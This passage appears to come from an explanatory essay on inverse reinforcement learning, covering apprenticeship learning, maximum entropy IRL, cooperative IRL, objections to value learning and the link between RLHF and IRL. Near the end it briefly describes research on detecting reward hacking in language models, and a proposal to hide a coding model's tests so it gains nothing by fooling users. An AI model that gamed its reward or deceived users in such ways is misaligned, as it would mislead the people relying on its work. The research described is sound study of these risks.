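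The method copies a driver who aims at other cars as faithfully as a careful one, because its guarantee is about the expert's own reward, even if that reward favours collisions. The match was looser in other respects. For example, the nasty expert spent 47 per cent of her time in the middle lane, while her imitator spent 32 per cent. Because nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, Abbeel and Ng could say only that the learner reproduced each one qualitatively. They also picked the final policies by inspection, so the results depended partly on the judgement of a person who knew what each style should look like.

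In the last two rows, both drivers were in collision 6 per cent of the time, one because she swerved back onto the road to hit people and the other because she paid no attention to them. Of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng report for each style, the one on collisions is the largest for the first driver and the smallest for the second. The theory doesn't promise that the weights will be meaningful, but here they seem to reflect a difference in intention that the collision rate alone does not show.

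### Choosing among policies that match

In the lane example, a driver who stays in the right lane on three quarters of trips and in the middle lane on the rest matches the expert exactly. So does a driver who picks a lane at random at every step, the right with probability 3/4 and the middle otherwise, even though this driver changes lanes often and the first never does so during a trip. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out that Abbeel and Ng had given no way to choose among such policies.

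Their answer was to pick the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy, meaning the one that is least committed to any particular path beyond what the match requires. Where actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where f_ζ is the total of each feature along the path ζ, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To fit θ, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts it by the difference between the expert's feature totals and those that the model expects. When the difference reaches zero the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over. In the lane example, if one discounts entropy over time in the same way as reward, the result is the driver who chooses afresh at each step.

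Maximum entropy IRL resembles the earlier model of a noisily rational person, but it assigns probabilities to whole paths. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them begin with the same turn. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. A person who chooses noisily at each junction is equally likely to take either first turn, so the route with its own first turn has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each.

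Ziebart and his colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the method predicted a route that overlapped with the real one for 78.8 per cent of its distance on average. The figure was 72.4 per cent for assuming that drivers take the fastest route, 75.3 for maximum margin planning, and 77.7 for the best version of the junction-by-junction model. The improvements were modest but statistically significant. The comparison did not include the 2004 algorithm.

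When outcomes are random, the entropy of a path in this formula includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the person's choices. Maximising it therefore favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A later version of the formula counts only the entropy of the choices, given what the person knew when she made them. By 2022 this version was the most popular formulation of IRL.

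Imperfect experts cause a different problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that still teaches the 2004 algorithm, notes that if no reward makes the expert better than every alternative, the max-margin step may return a margin of zero and weights of zero. This is harmless for someone who only wants to match the expert, since a zero margin means that some mixture of the policies already matches her, mistakes included, but someone who wants to recover her reward learns nothing from zero weights. Maximum margin planning lets the expert fall short of the alternatives, with a penalty, so it can still return informative weights.

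### Whether the learner needs the true reward

Matching the expert can work even when recovering the reward is impossible. Suppose Ada likes being in state 2, while Ben only likes getting there. No amount of watching would reveal this difference, but a learner that starts where they do and spends the same discounted time in state 2 earns as much reward as whichever of them it is copying.

The learner can also reduce the number of demonstrations it needs by leaving the reward partly unknown. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that chooses where to ask for the next demonstration. Once it knows that one action is better than another, further demonstrations might show by how much, but they won't change what it should do. On a 10 by 10 grid with two possible starting points, a learner that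 chose queries to improve its policy, giving more weight to states it would visit, reached zero loss within 50 queries. Choosing queries to learn the reward did worse. On a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two approaches performed about equally well, so the savings seem to depend on how many states the learner can ignore.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, reads the learned reward, which need not be the true one, as a classifier that tells the expert from the learner. Step 1 finds a feature pattern that distinguishes the expert from every policy so far, and step 3 looks for a policy that the classifier will label as the expert's. On this reading, the two steps form an adversarial game. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, write the game as a single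 problem, in which the apprentice minimises its shortfall against the expert under whichever candidate cost function makes that shortfall largest. They add a penalty for cost functions far from the designer's prior guess, and recover the 2004 formalism when they remove it.

Christiano concludes that the method will never do better than the expert and will reproduce every quirk of hers that the features can measure. This is true, to within ε, of a mixture that matches her, but not quite true of the list of policies. If the lane expert cares only about the right lane, the policy that never leaves it scores 4 to her 3, and a designer who knew what she cared about could pick that policy. Other methods also need some knowledge of what the expert wants to improve on her behavior. In Junca and Leiva's version, if the designer can rule out enough candidate costs, the apprentice may beat the expert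 under all those that remain. Bajgar and his colleagues assume that the expert errs at random, so an apprentice that infers her reward can avoid her errors.

Such knowledge also matters when the world changes. If roadworks close the right lane, no policy can achieve (3, 1), and the learner can't tell from the old feature expectations whether she would rather move to the middle or the left. It might be able to tell from the weights, but the guarantee does not cover them. Abbeel and Ng's later projects relied on the weights anyway. Lecture slides on their work describe a four-legged robot that learned a trade-off among 25 features on one board and then used it to plan paths across unfamiliar terrain. A car did the same with a new parking lot. These projects support the older view that a reward is useful because it transfers, at least between similar places.

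The guarantee also depends on the list of features. The features in the lane example don't count lane changes, so if the expert hates them, a policy that matches her perfectly on those features may still do badly by her true reward. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. A designer could avoid this loss by giving every state and action its own feature, but the 128 by 128 grid would then need 65,536 features, and with the earlier values of γ, ε and δ, the second theorem would require about 194 million demonstrations. Choosing fewer features in advance is hard, as Junca and Leiva observe. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to automate the choice and compared their method with the 2004 algorithm on a stretch of highway not used in training.

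Finally, the learner may be unable to do what the expert does. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn how. The classifier may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human", and the machine then keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score another way. He suggests that the human look at what the classifier has learned, stop collecting stars, and demonstrate a way of playing that the machine can copy. The 2004 algorithm doesn't allow this, because it treats the demonstrations as fixed. CIRL keeps the idea of matching features but lets the person choose her demonstrations with the learner in mind.

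## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016): the person as a partner

Robotics researchers mostly used IRL to teach particular skills. The proposal that a machine should learn people's values in general came from researchers who worried about what goal to give a machine far more capable than its designers. According to LessWrong's entry *value learning*, Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning what to value* that a machine built to maximise a reward signal could end up pursuing something quite different from what people value. He proposed giving the machine many candidate utility functions, each with a probability, rather than settling on one goal in advance. A utility function, like a reward function, scores outcomes by how good they are. The machine would then choose the action with the best average score.

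Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compares value learning to how children acquire values, and examines when a machine might have a motive to influence which values it learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Nate Soares's *The value learning problem* in *New report* (2015). Soares worried that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, which might not be what anyone intended.

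Russell's work connected this literature with IRL. In 2015 he, Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote a paper on research priorities for beneficial AI. A year later he, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel formally defined the value alignment problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The paper begins with two objections to using plain IRL for this purpose.

A robot that watches someone every morning could infer that she wants coffee, but if it adopted her reward function as its own, it would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising reward for her. A second problem is that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. She would teach better by explaining the steps and showing the robot where she keeps the spare coffee. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does,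 or make a few bad cups under her guidance. Plain IRL doesn't model any of this, because it assumes demonstration by expert, in which the person acts as well as she can on her own and ignores what the robot learns from watching her.

### The game

A CIRL game is an MDP with two players, a human H and a robot R, who both act at each step. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. At the start, chance picks θ and the first state from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. From then on both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. Their aim is to find the pair of policies that maximises

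$$E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where the expectation also covers the draw of θ. No rule tells the human to teach or the robot to learn. They have reason to do so because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them.

Each player's best action could depend on everything that has happened so far. Games in which players share a reward but see different things are among the hardest problems in planning. CIRL is easier because θ is the only information the players don't share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a list of what to do for each possible θ. When the human acts, the coordinator checks her action against the list and updates the probability of each θ.

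The coordinator's problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. In a POMDP, the probabilities of the hidden states summarize everything useful in past observations. Only θ is hidden here, so the robot can replace the history with the current state and its belief about θ. Solving the problem can still be very hard, and the solution assumes that the players can agree on their policies beforehand, which a robot and its owner may not be able to do.

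### Paperclips and staples

To compare CIRL with apprenticeship learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a game with a learning phase, in which the human can demonstrate, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. The robot learns nothing more during deployment, so its best policy is to act as if θ equaled the average of its belief.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

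Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Acting alone as an expert, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes demonstration by expert would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00 and loses 0.02. An expert would do that only at θ = 0.5, so the robot infers that value and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her total rises from 46.92 to 51, even though the robot's belief that θ = 0.5 is slightly wrong.

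The same trick helps whenever 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), which is when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it helps up to 51/92, or about 0.554. If the robot knows that she is teaching, it will take one of each to mean that θ is in this range. The average is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each, and neither player has a reason to change. Demonstration by expert is not stable in this way, since a human who knows that the robot is running IRL can do better by acting differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

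### The navigation experiment

They also tested teaching on a simulated robot that moves around a grid. The human steers it for the first half of the time, and it then acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot estimates the weights with maximum entropy IRL, which matches feature expectations. The simulated teacher works out what feature totals the robot would expect from someone with her true reward θ. She then picks the path τ that maximises

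$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta \, \|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

where φ(τ) is the path's own feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect, and η sets how much reward she will give up to be understood. In one example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. The teacher visits both of the good areas.

With 500 randomly chosen rewards in each condition, the measure was regret, the reward the robot lost compared with one that knew θ.

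| Number of features | Regret after expert's demonstration | Regret after teacher's demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

With 10 features, the squared error in the estimated reward fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, while regret fell by nearly three quarters. Good teaching can thus improve the robot's behavior without making its reward estimate much more accurate, which fits Abbeel and Ng's view that good performance doesn't require knowing the true reward. But the teacher was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its path, which real people would have to guess.

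CIRL builds on the two founding papers, and Russell and Abbeel, who each co-wrote one of them, also co-wrote CIRL. Plain IRL reappears as the robot's best response to demonstration by expert, and Ng and Russell's inequalities describe what the robot should believe under that assumption. The teacher's algorithm relies on Abbeel and Ng's result that policies with equal feature expectations have equal value. CIRL drops the fixed expert and the passive observer. It also has a precursor outside IRL, the hidden-goal MDP of Alan Fern and others, in which an assistant helps a person whose goal it can't see. Fern's model treats the person as part of the environment, so she has no incentive to teach.

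### What a machine can assume about people

A CIRL robot still has to assume something about how people's actions relate to what they want, and people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't distinguish mistakes from goals using behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's biases. Even an observer who knows the person's whole policy can't tell which reward function and planner produced it.

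If she makes coffee every morning, she may like coffee and plan well, hate coffee and always choose what is worst for her, or want nothing and act from habit. Each explanation can fit her behaviour in every situation, so watching her in more environments doesn't help, although it did help with the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. In symbols, if a planner p and a reward R produce her policy, so do −p and −R, where −p treats every reward as its negative.

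Simplicity is an inadequate guide to the right explanation, because two minus signs are enough to turn the sensible explanation into the perverse one, so the two are about equally simple. An explanation based on blind habit may be simpler than either, because a realistic account has to specify how much each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. That a realistic account must be more complex is a conjecture, but the argument from the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

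The best reply is that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let a machine infer the rest. A first step would be to rule out perverse planners. The robot still needs such assumptions when its partner explains herself. If she says she likes coffee, that is one more action, and the robot has to assume she is trying to tell it the truth.

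A more specific mistake is to confuse what people want with how they try to get it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, it should cook more vegetables, but if she chose them for her health and would rather have ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

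They show how badly this can go with an example that has three states. An agent waits in the first state, where the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave has a small chance of success. If it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or go on to a goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the first state. Say the chance of leaving is 1 in 100 and the goal's reward is 100. Going round the loop then averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives the stepping stone 5, because people like to see the agent there. Under the learned reward, staying on the stepping stone yields 5 per step, while the loop yields about 1.03. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually receives −1 per step, the worst possible result.

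This error can come from a common way of learning rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and fitted a reward to their choices. The method assumes that people judge a clip by the reward within it. If they judge it partly by where it is leading, the learned reward includes some of the future value. When the clips are single steps from the same state, Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant. They connect this result with an agent in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* that stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching the key. The reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 avoids this error because it subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves a promising state and gives no extra reward for staying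 there.

A better model of choice could reduce the confusion. Ng and Russell's IRL already assumes that people choose with the future in mind, so it can explain Alice's choice of vegetables by her desire for health, provided that health is part of the state and the observer knows what she believes about vegetables. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a similar model for comparisons in 2024. It may not be possible to separate means from ends perfectly, and in the three-state world a small error is enough to cause the problem. But in that world the agent can't revisit the goal often and can easily stay in an intermediate state. We don't know how many real tasks are like this.

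### Whether people have a single utility function

CIRL also assumes there is a θ to learn. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that there may not be. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, no utility function can represent them completely, and a robot is wrong to assume that a person has one, even if it is unsure which one. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) makes a related argument, based on theorems in ethics about goals that can't be reduced to each other.

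*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no reward function can match the majority preferences of three people, even though each person is consistent. One ranks three answers C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the last A, B, C. Two of the three people therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The usual method of fitting a reward to comparisons would give all three answers the same score and predict an even split on every pair.

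One response is to keep several objectives and rule out an option only if another is better on all of them. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still choose among the remaining options, either by weighting the objectives, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time. Another response is to learn preferences instead of a reward, and look for a policy that no other policy beats in a head-to-head vote. Zeng and colleagues report that one such method won about 60 per cent of comparisons against ordinary RLHF on a summarising task. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure that simple utility functions obscure, and that a machine could use this structure to infer some values from others.

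The most practical reply is that a machine rarely needs a complete account of someone's values. A reward function can describe what she wants from a house or a piece of code well enough to be useful, even if no reward function describes how she weighs liberty against equality. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited, supervised tools. His objection is stronger against the attempt, described in *What is ambitious value learning?*, to define the behaviour people would want from an AI system in general.

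### How RLHF is related to IRL

RLHF, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs, is now much more widely used than CIRL. It usually treats the person as noisily rational when choosing between two answers, with each answer's reward in place of the value Q*. The designer fits a reward to many such choices, then trains the language model to score highly on that reward without straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour. People can also judge things that they could not demonstrate. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons.

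Zeng and colleagues show that the reward-fitting step is a special case of IRL. Their version of IRL looks for the reward that makes a demonstrated answer most probable among all possible answers. When there are only two answers and the original model assigns them equal probability, this becomes the usual model of a comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences as separate branches of the same field.

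RLHF's mathematical resemblance to Ng and Russell's algorithms does not show that it came from them. Christiano and colleagues placed their work within research on learning from ratings and rankings, and mentioned recent work on IRL with neural networks as part of the same trend towards larger systems. RLHF has a clearer link to value learning as an alignment problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed learning a reward from a user's feedback as a general approach to alignment, lists Soares's report and the 2015 paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark among the work it builds on. On this evidence, the alignment literature influenced RLHF's purpose.

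Other work on language models uses IRL directly. *IR³* (2026) applies a form of maximum entropy IRL to a model before and after RLHF, to reconstruct what the training rewarded and detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted. As in earlier IRL, the reward remains ambiguous because different reward functions can explain the same behavior.

### Attempts to scale assistance games

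Researchers now usually call CIRL games assistance games. Until recently they had solved only very small ones, with perhaps ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals (*AssistanceZero*, ICML 2025). The human wants to build a particular house, and the assistant has to work out which one while helping.

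A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to place almost no blocks, because most of the ones it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the house and the human's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated human, it built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared models of how people play. Models that played nearly optimally, including a noisily rational one, predicted real players badly and built much faster than they did. Models that imitated recordings predicted people well but built too slowly. Training with a combination of the two produced the best assistants, which supports the view that a robot needs evidence about how people behave as well as an assumption that they have goals.

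In a study, real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant that imitated one. The assistant could learn from corrections, such as by removing the other extra blocks when it built the walls too high and the player broke one. The study did not include a full RLHF assistant, because the usual method of comparing single responses doesn't suit a game where most actions are small movements. The training also kept the model of the human fixed, so it scaled up the robot's side of CIRL more than the human's incentive to teach.

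Other researchers have returned to how the human teaches the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the robot can learn the human's goal in one step if she acts to be understood and the robot interprets her actions accordingly. They tested this on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn good policies over repeated rounds without a central planner.

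Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a conversation with a language model as an assistance game, in which the messages are the actions and the user's task is the hidden goal. The model would be rewarded for completing the task by the end, so it would have a reason to ask what the user meant. For a coding task, some of the tests could be hidden from the user so that the model would gain nothing by fooling them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to deciding when to ask. It evaluates its agent with simulated users who differ from the agent's own model of a user, since an assistant can't expect to have a perfect model of the person it is helping.
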